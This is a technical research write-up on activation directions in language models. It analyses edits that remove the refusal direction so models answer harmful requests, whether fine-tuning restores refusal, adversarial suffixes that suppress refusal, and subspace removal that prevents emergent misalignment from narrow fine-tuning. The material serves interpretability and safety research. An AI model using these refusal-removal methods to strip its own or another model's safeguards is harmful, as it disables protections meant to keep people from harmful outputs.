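A cosine also needs a baseline, so an experimenter should find out how much the direction varies between repeated runs before calling a rotation large or small. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) computed a direction for one tendency from separate training runs on the same data, and the cosines between runs were only 0.75 to 0.84. They rescaled the activations before comparing them, so these figures don't carry over directly to Llama.

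Because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed each checkpoint's own direction, their results don't show whether the original one would still have worked. Geometry gives a rough idea of what an outdated direction misses. If a signal lies entirely along rₖ and the experimenter removes r₀, the fraction of its length that survives is

√(1 − (r₀·rₖ)²)

The share of the signal left behind is 10% for a cosine of 0.995, 22% for 0.976 (the unrounded value for Mistral after distillation) and 56% for 0.83. Removing an outdated direction can therefore leave a substantial signal even when its cosine with the current one looks high. To test whether the old direction still carries the disposition, the experimenter has to remove each direction separately on the same prompts.

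### Refusal returns and the edit stays

A removal can be made permanent by editing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

The edited matrix's output has no component along r. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five chat models this way to stop them from refusing, then trained them further by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate 262,144 answers from OpenOrca, a public collection of general questions and tasks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models wrote their own answers, and a separate model trained on human preferences scored them.

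Both methods worked slightly against the edit, though the team didn't choose the data to undo it. About 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers (roughly 260) are refusals, and the scoring model gave low scores to harmful answers. The table shows the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
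| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

To summarize how much of the edit's effect lasted, they calculated

preservation = (original rate − rate after training) / (original rate − rate after the edit)

A value of 1 means the edit kept its full effect, and 0 means the model returned to its original refusal rate. For Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, preservation is (0.98 − 0.45)/(0.98 − 0.04) = 0.56. The average over the five models was 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.98 after RLHF.

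As a control, the team gave the unedited models the same supervised fine-tuning. Their average refusal rate rose only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.94, but SOLAR's rose from 0.60 to 0.79. After identical training, the edited SOLAR still refused 17 percentage points less often than the unedited one, although its preservation of −0.04 suggests that the edit had lost all its effect. A fairer formula would replace the original rate in the numerator with the unedited model's rate after training. With that change, preservation is 0.30 for SOLAR and averages 0.38 across the five models.

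The large gap between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF doesn't show that RLHF generally preserves edits better. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two because the data and settings differed. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was ten times smaller for RLHF. The team also didn't report how often unedited models refuse after RLHF, so RLHF might have weakened refusal by itself and made the edit look more durable.

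They argue that recovery depends on how strongly the training data oppose the edit. A second edit, which made answers shorter, supports this on average. Few OpenOrca examples reward long answers, and preservation after supervised fine-tuning was 0.73, compared with 0.31 for refusal. But SOLAR's answers returned to their full length after the same training. The team leaves a direct test, which would vary the share of refusals in the data, to future work.

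The way the team made the edits may also explain why Qwen3-14B and SOLAR recovered the most. The team removed the refusal direction completely from the three Llama models but only partly from these two, by an amount that varied from layer to layer. Training may be able to amplify a signal that an edit has only weakened, although the difference could equally come from the model families.

### Check whether refusal uses the old direction

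Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, could have restored refusal by simply reversing the edit. Glass and colleagues checked this in the weights. Let E be the change that the edit made and U the change that later training made. The fraction of the edit that training reversed is

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / |E|²

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the dot product of the two changes. The reversal was at most 0.79% in any run and averaged 0.09%, so training restored refusal without undoing the edit.

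The model may still use r if the reversal is low. Suppose the weights that write along r were (3, 4) before the edit and (0, 0) after it, so E = (−3, −4). If training changes them to (0.3, 0.4), the reversal is 2.5/25 = 10%. An equally large change, to (−0.4, 0.3), gives a reversal of zero. In the second case the model writes along r again, but in response to different inputs.

The measurements look more like the second case. Relative to the original weights, training changed what the models wrote along r about 2.9 times as much as what they wrote along a random direction. In the runs where the comparison was possible, this change was nearly perpendicular to the original weights, with an average cosine of 0.071. The changes were small, about 2% of the original weights' size for refusal after supervised fine-tuning. But a small change could still matter if it responded specifically to harmful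 requests, because most of what a model normally writes along r may be unrelated to them.

Glass and colleagues expect that the old direction no longer mediates the recovered refusals, but they state that they didn't test this. To test it, an experimenter would record the component of the retrained model's activations along r on harmful and harmless requests, then remove r from the activations at every layer and count refusals. Next, they would compute a new difference in means, subtract its component along r so that the two directions don't overlap, and remove the remaining direction from the activations. Both removals need a control direction that carries a similar amount of variance.

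| Old direction removed | New direction removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals fall | Little change | Refusal runs through the old direction again |
| Little change | Refusals fall | Refusal has moved to another direction |
| Refusals fall | Refusals fall | Refusal uses both |
| Little change | Little change | The routes back each other up, or refusal uses directions that neither removal covers |

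A result that matches the last row is a reason to remove both directions together, as in the tests for backups. Some training methods are designed to spread refusal over more directions, which could produce the same pattern.

If refusal depends on a different direction after further training, it may already have depended partly on that direction in the original model. The experimenter can check this by testing the new direction in the original model. If the component along that direction already differed between harmful and harmless requests, and removing the direction had some effect on refusal, then training probably strengthened an existing mechanism. If neither was true, training more likely created a new one.

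### Hold a subspace out of training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf tested whether this broad misalignment can form while a particular subspace is unavailable.

The subspaces came from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any of this fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless writer and once after one describing a careful writer. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the writer. The main directions of these differences formed a four-dimensional subspace at each of three layers. Nadaf saved these subspaces before training began, so the results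 of training couldn't influence the choice of directions.

During fine-tuning on bad financial advice, Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations at those three layers on every run:

x′ = x − Q(Qᵀx)

where the columns of Q are the four directions. The formula also applies to the error signal that travels backward through the model during training, so the earlier layers got no signal through the removed directions. After training, Nadaf took the removal off and tested the model normally. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

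| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | None |
| Subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Subspace removed from an already fine-tuned model | 17.7%, down from 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Main direction added to the original model | 45.4%, up from zero | 0.0% |

The first two rows combine three training runs each. Removing the subspace during training completely prevented broad misalignment, as it also did with data on extreme sports. A second pass through the financial data raised the rate to only 0.02%, compared with 25.3% when the subspace was not removed. Removing the subspace after training reduced misalignment by only 36% (95% interval: 17% to 52%).

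The 45.4% rate comes from a dose of 0.30 times the typical activation length, the largest at which nearly all answers stayed coherent. At 0.50, fewer than 5% were coherent. The rate rose steadily with the dose, from 0.3% at 0.15 to 5.6% at 0.20 and 19.8% at 0.25. This is good evidence of sufficiency at those doses, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning shifts the activations by the same amount.

The main result has two important weaknesses. First, the random control discussed earlier leaves open whether removing any heavily used subspace would have worked as well. Second, the narrow behavior disappeared too. After ordinary fine-tuning, 90.2% of the model's answers to financial questions showed the reckless behavior it had learned, but after fine-tuning without the subspace, none did.

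Nadaf explains the collapse by arguing that giving reckless advice is part of the disposition, so preventing one prevents the other. But the removal may instead have stopped the model from learning much from the data, or from portraying any bad character. The measure can't separate these explanations, because the same alignment score determines both the narrow and broad rates, and a model whose answers all look well aligned must score zero on both. Nadaf also fine-tuned a model on good advice under the same removal, and it kept that behavior 100% of the time, but aligned answers guarantee a high score on that test too.

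Two further tests would help. One is to compare how well the models predict held-out examples of bad advice, since a model that learned nothing from the data would do no better than the original. The other is to ask the model to write a reckless character. Nadaf had such a test but didn't run it on this model.

Drake and Eberstadt's results partly answer the objection. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws and removed a single persona direction from the activations throughout. This reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction reduced it only to 4.4%. The model still learned most of the narrow skill, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% when they removed the random direction. They measured code security separately from misalignment, so a fall in misalignment doesn't automatically lower the rate of insecure code.

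This makes it less likely that holding out a direction works only by blocking all learning. However, the removal reduced misalignment by only about two thirds, and the result comes from one training run. Insecure code also resembles misaligned behavior much less than reckless advice does, so it may be easier to separate from a persona. Nadaf's finding of complete prevention comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model.

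### Ways to oppose a direction during training

Different ways of keeping training from using a subspace can have very different effects. Besides removing the subspace from the activations, Nadaf tried removing it from the weight gradient, the list of changes that training is about to make to the weights. This prevented the trained matrices from learning to write into the subspace, but broad misalignment was almost the same with this gradient filter (26.6%) as without it (26.7%).

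That result makes sense if the model already has parts that write into the subspace. Suppose one of them writes along r whenever some earlier signal s is active. The filter stops training from changing how strongly that part writes, but training can still make s active more often. The component along r then grows even though no new weights write along r. Removing the component from the activations works wherever it comes from.

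Nadaf also tried the reverse filter, which allowed only changes that write into the subspace. Misalignment reached 11.5%, and the model learned about half of the narrow behavior, so training can work through the subspace to some extent. All the gradient experiments trained only two kinds of matrix, while the activation experiments trained seven, so each result is comparable only with its own control.

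Subtracting a direction during training can even backfire. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and subtracted a fixed multiple of a persona direction from the activations throughout. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. Subtracting a random vector of the same size gave 15.5% to 19.4%. (Nadaf describes the increase as coming from a single run, but Drake and Eberstadt report all three.)

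They explain that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose a model fits its data best when its component along r is 3. If the experimenter always subtracts 4, the model has to produce 7 to end up at 3. When the subtraction stops, the component is 7. Training doesn't compensate for removal in this way, because removal sets the component to zero however much the model produces.

The increase is evidence that the direction matters for this disposition, since random vectors didn't cause it. But a researcher who expected that opposing the direction would lower misalignment might have read the same increase as evidence against the claim, so researchers have to specify the operation as well as the direction when they make the prediction.

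### Suppression or removal

An edit suppresses a disposition if it stops the behavior but leaves the mechanism behind it intact. Nadaf proposed testing for this by measuring how large a dose of the direction brings the behavior back. If the edit removed the disposition, eliciting the behavior should take a larger dose than in the unedited model, or each dose should have a weaker effect.

Nadaf applied the test to the original model after editing six of its matrices, two at each of the three layers, so that they couldn't write into the subspace. Nadaf measured the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones without generating text. The preference rose past a set threshold at a dose of 0.15 in both the edited and unedited models. It then rose 21% faster with dose in the edited model, so Nadaf concluded that the edit had suppressed the disposition without removing it.

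The unchanged dose is weaker evidence than it seems. The edit limited what six matrices could write into the subspace, but the experimenter's injection bypasses those matrices, and later layers can still respond to it. They could do so even if the edit had stopped every layer from writing there. The test can therefore detect damage to the parts of the model that read the signal, but it can miss even a complete edit to the parts that write it.

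In a second, more convincing measurement, Nadaf repeated the reckless-writer and careful-writer comparison on the edited model. About 97% of the resulting direction lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared. No training followed the edit, so the edited weights hadn't changed back. The model has 48 layers, and the ones Nadaf hadn't edited were still writing into the subspace. The same problem occurs when a direction is removed at one layer and returns at another.

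Several other measurements can help to tell suppression from removal.

| Measurement after the edit | Sign of suppression |
|---|---|
| Component along the direction | It still differs between the two kinds of prompt |
| Behavior under unusual instructions | It returns in some contexts |
| Further training on a few examples | It returns faster than a model without the disposition learns it |

Nadaf tried the second of these measurements with a prompt that made bad behavior seem expected. The edited model's preference for misaligned answers increased, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it crossed the threshold.

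After the refusal edits, the average refusal rate rose from 0.06 to 0.61 during training on 262,144 examples, of which roughly 260 were refusals. This quick recovery suggests that much of the mechanism for refusing had survived. To confirm that, an experimenter would need to give the same data to a model that had never learned to refuse. If its refusal rate rose just as fast, the recovery would be little evidence of what the edit had left behind.

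### Necessary to form and necessary to express

A direction is necessary for a disposition's expression if removing the direction from a trained model reduces the behavior. It is necessary for the disposition's formation if a model doesn't acquire the disposition when the direction is absent during training that normally produces it. Nadaf's results show that testing these two claims requires different comparisons.

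| | Tested with the subspace intact | Tested with the subspace removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 27.7% | 17.7% |
| Trained with the subspace removed | 0.0% | Not tested |

Comparing the figures in the first column tests formation, and comparing those in the first row tests expression. The 17.7% comes from a separately trained model that scored 27.9% without the removal. By these figures, all of the misalignment needed the subspace to form, but only about a third of it needed the subspace to be expressed.

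A direction can be necessary for learning a disposition but not for expressing it after training, or the reverse. A model might need the direction to begin learning the disposition, then develop other mechanisms that don't depend on it. Or it might use the direction when it is available during training, but learn the same behavior another way when it isn't. In the second case, removing the direction from the finished model would have a large effect, but blocking it during training wouldn't stop the model from learning the behavior.

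Nadaf suggests two explanations for the misalignment that remained when the direction was removed after training. The fine-tuned model may have had other mechanisms for producing misalignment, or removing the direction at three layers may have been too weak to block its effect. Drake and Eberstadt's results show that the choice of layers matters. In a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on bad medical advice, removing the persona direction over a band of layers lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing it at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1%, but fewer answers were coherent, so some of the extra drop may come from damage to the model. Nadaf cites the drop to 9.8% alongside the results on holding a direction out during training, but Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction after training, so the drop measures an effect on the expression of misalignment.

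Nadaf did not test the trained model with the removal still on, and that test matters for the claim that the disposition never formed. During training, the removal kept the model's component in the subspace at zero. When Nadaf took the removal off, the component returned to its natural value, which in a well-behaved model may favor careful answers. The model could have learned to misbehave without the subspace and then behaved well because the subspace was back. In that case the disposition formed and the subspace masks it, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. If the model also stayed aligned with the removal on, the claim that the disposition never formed would be much stronger.

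A claim about formation also has to specify the training data and method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with low-rank adapters, small added matrices that change while the original weights stay fixed. After this training, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. When they trained all the weights on the same data, the rate was 0.3%, so there was almost no disposition to prevent. The direction can also depend on the data. Removing the persona direction they had derived from insecure code didn't reduce misalignment in the model trained on medical advice.

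For refusal, the evidence on expression is much better than the evidence on formation. The refusal edits come close to testing formation, because three of the models started further training with weights that couldn't write along r, and refusal returned anyway. But that training could have changed the weights so that they wrote along r again. A proper test would remove the direction from the activations at every layer throughout the training that teaches a model to refuse.

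Such a test needs a direction from somewhere else, since a model that has never refused has no refusals from which to compute one. The direction could come from a chat model built on the same pretrained model. Drake and Eberstadt showed that this kind of transfer can work, at least when the direction is added rather than removed. Adding a persona direction from one model raised misalignment to 2.8% in another that shared only its pretraining, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The experimenter would then count the new model's refusals of harmful and harmless requests with and without the removal.

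## Decide whether the disposition is distributed

If a researcher tries several directions and none removes the disposition, that is weak evidence that the disposition is distributed, because the search may have missed a direction that would remove it.

Two studies of Qwen3-8B show how much the result can depend on the search for a direction. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removed a difference-in-means direction and got harmful answers to 7% of harmful requests. Single directions computed in three other ways gave 2% to 23%, and Winninger concluded that refusal in large reasoning models occupies several dimensions. Yet Yamaguchi and colleagues removed one difference-in-means direction from the same model and measured an average compliance score of 0.60 on requests that it had always refused. The studies used different requests and scoring, but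 that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The evidence on GPT-OSS-20B conflicts in a similar way. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested three directions in this model. One turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, another turned none, and the third stopped 88% of refusals only by making the text incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues' direction scored 0.56 in the same model, even with every unfinished response counted as a failure.

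The method of removal can matter as much as the direction. Reblitz-Richardson edited one layer of OLMo-3-7B so that it could no longer write along a refusal direction, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero. Deleting the component along that direction from the residual stream at a single layer changed the model's decision on 50 of 100 requests, but 33 of those changes were from answering to refusing. Deleting random directions changed no decisions. An experimenter who tried only the second method might conclude that no single direction controls refusal in this model.

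### Five meanings of "distributed"

A claim that a disposition is distributed needs positive evidence of its own, and the evidence depends on what the claim means.

| Meaning | Positive result it predicts |
|---|---|
| Interchangeable directions: many directions affect one mechanism | Each direction works alone, and removing a second one adds little |
| Independent mechanisms: separate processes each contribute to the behavior | Disabling one process leaves the others working, and the effects add up |
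| Context-specific directions: the model uses different directions for different prompts | Each direction controls the behavior in its own context and not in the others |
| Nonlinear representation: the behavior depends on a combination of components that no weighted sum captures | A nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, and the effect of one direction depends on the component along another |
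| One direction, many writers: many parts of the model add to the same direction | Removing the direction stops the behavior, but removing any one part hardly weakens it |

One direction can mediate a disposition even if other directions are interchangeable with it or many model components write to it. Removing one direction eliminated OLMo-3-7B's refusals, for example, but many attention heads contributed to the refusal signal. The largest contributor supplied only 11.7% of the heads' total, the top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. These small contributions add up along a single direction, although Reblitz-Richardson describes the result as a cone of refusal directions.

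Context-specific directions would contradict a claim of completeness. The 11 distinct directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* may be context-specific, as may the separate prompt and reasoning directions in reasoning models. However, a low cosine similarity between two directions doesn't show that they control behavior on different prompts. Showing this requires a removal test in both contexts, like the earlier one on Gemma's refusals of harmful requests and of questions about itself.

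### Cones of refusal directions

The best-known argument that refusal has more than one dimension comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They found directions by optimization instead of averaging, gradually adjusting a random vector toward three goals. Removing the vector should make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

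On seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, removing the optimized direction was about as effective as removing the difference in means and had fewer side effects. For example, removing the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 2B's TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimized direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across the models, the drop was on average about 40% smaller with the optimized direction. Part of the TruthfulQA loss that Arditi and colleagues observed may therefore come from other information in the difference in means rather than from refusal itself.

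The team then looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction works. They optimized several perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N together and considered every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

These combinations form a cone. With two vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is like the corner of a room. The coefficients can't be negative because a negative multiple would push toward compliance.

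To test a cone, the team drew 256 directions from it and removed each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But as the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect, and in Gemma 2 2B the weakest became much less effective at five dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions in which to fit perpendicular directions.

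Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions in a cone have different effects. They sampled several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful result for each prompt. For comparison, they randomly sampled the same number of answers using a single direction. Varying the direction did better with few attempts, but with many attempts the randomness of the answers mattered more. This suggests different directions work on somewhat different prompts, but the effect could be small.

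### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation does not change its component along r at that point in the model, but it can change the component along r in later layers. For example, if the component along v is 4 and a later layer adds half of it to the component along r, removing v lowers the later component along r by 2.

Wollschläger and colleagues optimized a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then removed each of the two in turn. Removing either one made the other less prominent in later layers, so the two directions were not independent even though they were perpendicular.

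They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ removed, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ removed, μ)

where x is the activation at that layer, and the removal applies to all earlier layers too. Removing either direction must leave the other just as prominent as before. The team added a penalty for violations to the optimization and searched for one direction after another, each independent of the difference in means and of all the directions found before it.

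They found several such directions. Each one suppressed refusal more than a random vector did, though the later ones worked less well than the earlier ones. When the team removed them together from Gemma 2 2B, the rate of harmful answers rose with every added direction. With four or more directions, the rate exceeded the one for the difference in means, but directions beyond the fourth added little. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers together did not produce a similar improvement.

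This is much better evidence than a failed search, because it shows effects that add up. It also suggests that a model can stop refusing while the difference-in-means component stays near its usual size. But the team enforced independence only for one removal at a time, so removing four directions together may have weakened that component. Measuring the component during the joint removal would show whether it did.

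The team tested whether prompts can affect an independent direction by optimizing adversarial suffixes to suppress the first one they had found. The suffixes reduced the activations' component along that direction and made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Prompts can therefore affect the direction. But because these suffixes were built to suppress it, the result doesn't show how much the model relies on the direction when it refuses an ordinary request.

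Wollschläger and colleagues optimized every direction toward the same target responses, which they produced by removing and adding the difference-in-means direction. Each new direction was therefore trained to reproduce that direction's effects. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that they can't rule out refusal mechanisms outside the cones. Results also varied a lot between runs, and the team trained five candidates for each independent direction and kept the best.

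### From many directions to many mechanisms

Even a perfect cone doesn't show that a model has several mechanisms. The earlier toy model refuses when a + c exceeds 1, and a harmful request sets both signals to 0.8. Consider a unit direction at an angle φ from the a-axis toward the c-axis. Removing it from a harmful request leaves a total of

a + c = 0.8 × (1 − sin 2φ)

The difference between harmful and harmless activations is (0.8, 0.8), which has a length of 1.13, so that is the natural dose for addition.

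| Angle φ | Total after removal from a harmful request | Total after adding 1.13 to a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (signal a alone) | 0.80, complies | 1.13, refuses |
| 30° | 0.11, complies | 1.55, refuses |
| 45° (difference in means) | 0.00, complies | 1.60, refuses |
| 90° (signal c alone) | 0.80, complies | 1.13, refuses |

Every direction in this quarter of the plane passes both tests, so the model has a two-dimensional refusal cone. The signals a and c don't depend on each other, since removing either one leaves the other at 0.8, but the model compares only one total with one threshold.

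Representational independence rules out that one signal drives the other, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. In the example, one part of the model might detect dangerous topics and write a while another detects hostile wording and writes c, or a single harm detector might write both.

The same reasoning applies to larger cones. If one signal is spread equally over five perpendicular directions, removing any one direction deletes a fifth of the signal. If that loss is enough to stop the model from refusing, all five directions will pass the removal test. The directions along the edges of such a cone should be the weakest, and they should weaken further as the cone gains dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues report that the edges of their cones tend to fail first. Their results are therefore compatible with one signal and a threshold, although they don't exclude several mechanisms.

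Other results also suggest that the number of directions is a poor measure of the number of mechanisms. The three refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared pointed in quite different directions but acted through nearly the same circuits. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically distinct vectors have equivalent effects on behavior, so we can't tell from the effects alone what any of them represents.

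To show that there are two mechanisms, an experimenter has to separate their causes. If a responds to topic and c to wording, a polite request for bomb instructions should raise only a, and an insulting question about gardening should raise only c. Disabling the part of the model that writes a should leave c unchanged, and vice versa. If a single detector produced both signals, they would rise and fall together in these tests.

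### How many directions an experimenter has to remove

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied a different quantity, the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behavior. Let S(k) be the success rate when the experimenter adds or removes k directions together. A behavior has steering dimensionality t if

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k below t

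S(k) ≈ S(t) for k of t or more

Control must improve as the number of directions increases to t and then level off, both when the directions are added and when they are removed. A response counts as a success only if it is coherent and shows the intended behavior.

The team tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with one, two, three and five directions. They studied two kinds of refusal. Safety refusal is the usual response to a harmful request. General refusal follows an instruction to refuse everything, including harmless questions about physics.

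One direction was enough to control safety refusal in both Llama and Qwen, and using more directions helped little. This held even when the prompt also instructed the model to decline harmful requests. Five directions were not enough to control general refusal. In Llama, adding directions to the activations could induce refusals, with little improvement beyond three, but removing them didn't stop refusals in any of the four test settings. In Qwen, removing them affected refusals but also damaged the generated text.

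The finding on safety refusal is consistent with the cones. Steering dimensionality is the number of directions the experimenter has to remove together, while a cone contains many directions that each work alone. Wang and colleagues also found that distinct single directions gave comparable control. The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B each had a weaker effect, so it took four of them to outperform the difference in means.

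A dimensionality of one also doesn't rule out a minor second mechanism. The team tested each removal setting on 50 requests, with three responses to each. If one direction stops 95% of refusals, a second mechanism that causes the rest will affect only two or three of the 50 requests, and the curve will look flat.

The result for general refusal is harder to interpret because it is mostly a failed search. The team computed those directions from the activation at the end of texts that paired a harmless question with a written refusal or a written answer. The refusal has already happened by that point, so the directions may represent the fact that the preceding text is a refusal rather than the decision to refuse. The team also removed the directions only in the middle third of the model, so later layers could have restored the signal. And a model that refuses because it has been told to may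 be using its general ability to follow instructions, which no refusal direction would capture.

The extraction method mattered even for safety refusal. The team used three methods, but only two gave effective control in Llama. The third, principal component analysis, subtracts the average difference between paired prompts before looking for directions. If every pair differs by roughly (3, 4), this step removes (3, 4) and leaves only the small variations around it. That may be why the method failed in Llama, although it worked in Qwen.

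The comparison between the two kinds of refusal gives some evidence that there are context-specific directions, because removing the safety directions did little to stop general refusals. But the evidence is incomplete, because removing the general directions didn't cleanly stop either kind.

### Reading a removal curve by dimension

A removal curve shows how often the behavior still occurs as the experimenter deletes more directions. The table below gives invented data for two models, each tested on 100 harmful requests. The random columns give the average for many random subspaces with the same number of dimensions and a similar share of the activations' variance.

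| Directions removed | Model A refuses | A, random | A, coherent | Model B refuses | B, random | B, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| 1 | 9 | 95 | 99 | 85 | 96 | 99 |
| 2 | 8 | 95 | 98 | 72 | 95 | 99 |
| 4 | 8 | 94 | 97 | 44 | 94 | 97 |
| 8 | 7 | 91 | 95 | 10 | 92 | 95 |
| 16 | 6 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 71 | 60 |

Refusal in model A is concentrated. Intervening on one direction stops nearly all refusals and leaves the text coherent, while random directions have almost no effect. The next seven directions stop only two more refusals, no more than random directions do. Other single directions may still work as well as this one.

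The disposition looks distributed in model B. Removing each additional direction stops more refusals, while the random curve and the coherence score hardly change up to eight directions. We can learn little about either model from the row for 16 directions, because by then removing random directions also reduces refusals and much of the text is broken.

A curve like B's can also come from a single signal and a poor choice of directions. If the signal is spread equally over the eight directions, removing one deletes 12.5% of it, removing two deletes 25% and removing four deletes 50%, close to the declines in the table. The experimenter should search within the eight-dimensional subspace for the best single direction and test it on new requests. If removing that direction alone brings refusals down to about 10, refusal was concentrated in that direction.

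This check works because, if refusal depends on only one weighted sum of the activation in the later layers, w·x, removing the direction of w sets that sum to zero on every prompt, however many separate signals contribute to it. If no single direction in the subspace is enough, the later layers probably use more than one such sum or combine the components nonlinearly. Either would count against a single-direction account. The search could also miss a direction that exists, so the experimenter should first confirm that it finds the right one in a model where the direction is known.

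If either of two signals is enough to produce the behavior, the curve stays flat after the first is removed and falls only after both are.

Winninger's results for Qwen3-8B resemble model B. The unmodified model gave no harmful answers, and the table shows the rate after removal.

| How Winninger found the directions | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 7% | | |
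| Separate differences for clusters of topics | 2% | 22% | 37% |
| Wollschläger and colleagues' cone method | 23% | 28% | 34% |
| Directions to which a nonlinear classifier is most sensitive | 20% | 62% | 73% |

Removing up to ten random directions had no effect, and the model kept its score on MMLU, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, however, random removal raised the rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%, so that model's curve is much harder to interpret.

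The rise from 20% to 73% is evidence that the extra directions matter. But the dimension depends heavily on the method, since three directions gave anywhere from 22% to 62%. The extra directions also did poorly when Winninger added them to the activations. The second induced some refusals but soon produced gibberish, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. Since Yamaguchi and colleagues succeeded with one direction, Winninger's method quite possibly split a mostly concentrated signal among several.

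In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found a similar contrast in small models trained on simple tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an even or odd number of ones. Removing the direction found by a linear probe reduced accuracy by at most 4.9% on two of the tasks, but a new probe trained after the removal could still decode the answer. Jiang then kept removing directions, up to a limit of 100, until linear probes failed. This eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 4%.

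Retraining the probe is a low-compute check on any removal that appears to have no effect. But retraining doesn't show that the models needed many directions, because the probe's direction may differ from the one the later layers use.

Jiang's third task, tracking the depth of nested brackets, shows why the random curve matters. In a transformer with 128 dimensions, removing 32 chosen directions eliminated 83% of the accuracy, compared with 4% for 32 random ones. Removing 100 chosen directions eliminated 93%, but removing 100 random ones also eliminated 59%.

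### When no weighted sum is enough

A nonlinear representation can make both linear probes and removal tests give misleading results. Suppose a model refuses when two activation components, u and v, have the same sign. Harmful requests have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and a linear probe cannot separate them.

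Removing u still stops every refusal, because the model can no longer compare the two signs. This makes u look like an ordinary refusal direction. But changing u from 1 to −1 stops a refusal when v is 1 and causes one when v is −1. This reversal is expected if the representation is nonlinear, but not if refusal depends on a single weighted sum.

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) treats refusal as a curved region made up of many related directions, but the evidence for this is still thin. Some of the directions it found were moderately or strongly aligned, but they were neither identical nor strictly perpendicular. This would fit a curved region, but it would fit a cone of interchangeable directions about as well.

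One of Jiang's training runs provides a more direct hint, although it did not involve refusal. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new linear probe predicted the answer with 51.4% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the model lost no accuracy. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form. This happened in only one run, and Jiang notes that nobody has a reliable way to remove everything that nonlinear probes could detect.

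### A positive control from training

Experimenters should try a test for distributed refusal on models whose refusals were deliberately made more or less concentrated. Labunets (2026) came close to this in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* by varying how refusals begin.

The idea is that a model trained on refusals that all start with "I" receives nearly the same training signal from every example, so the resulting changes in its activations point in similar directions. More varied openings should spread those changes out. Labunets measured the spread with the stable rank

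stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

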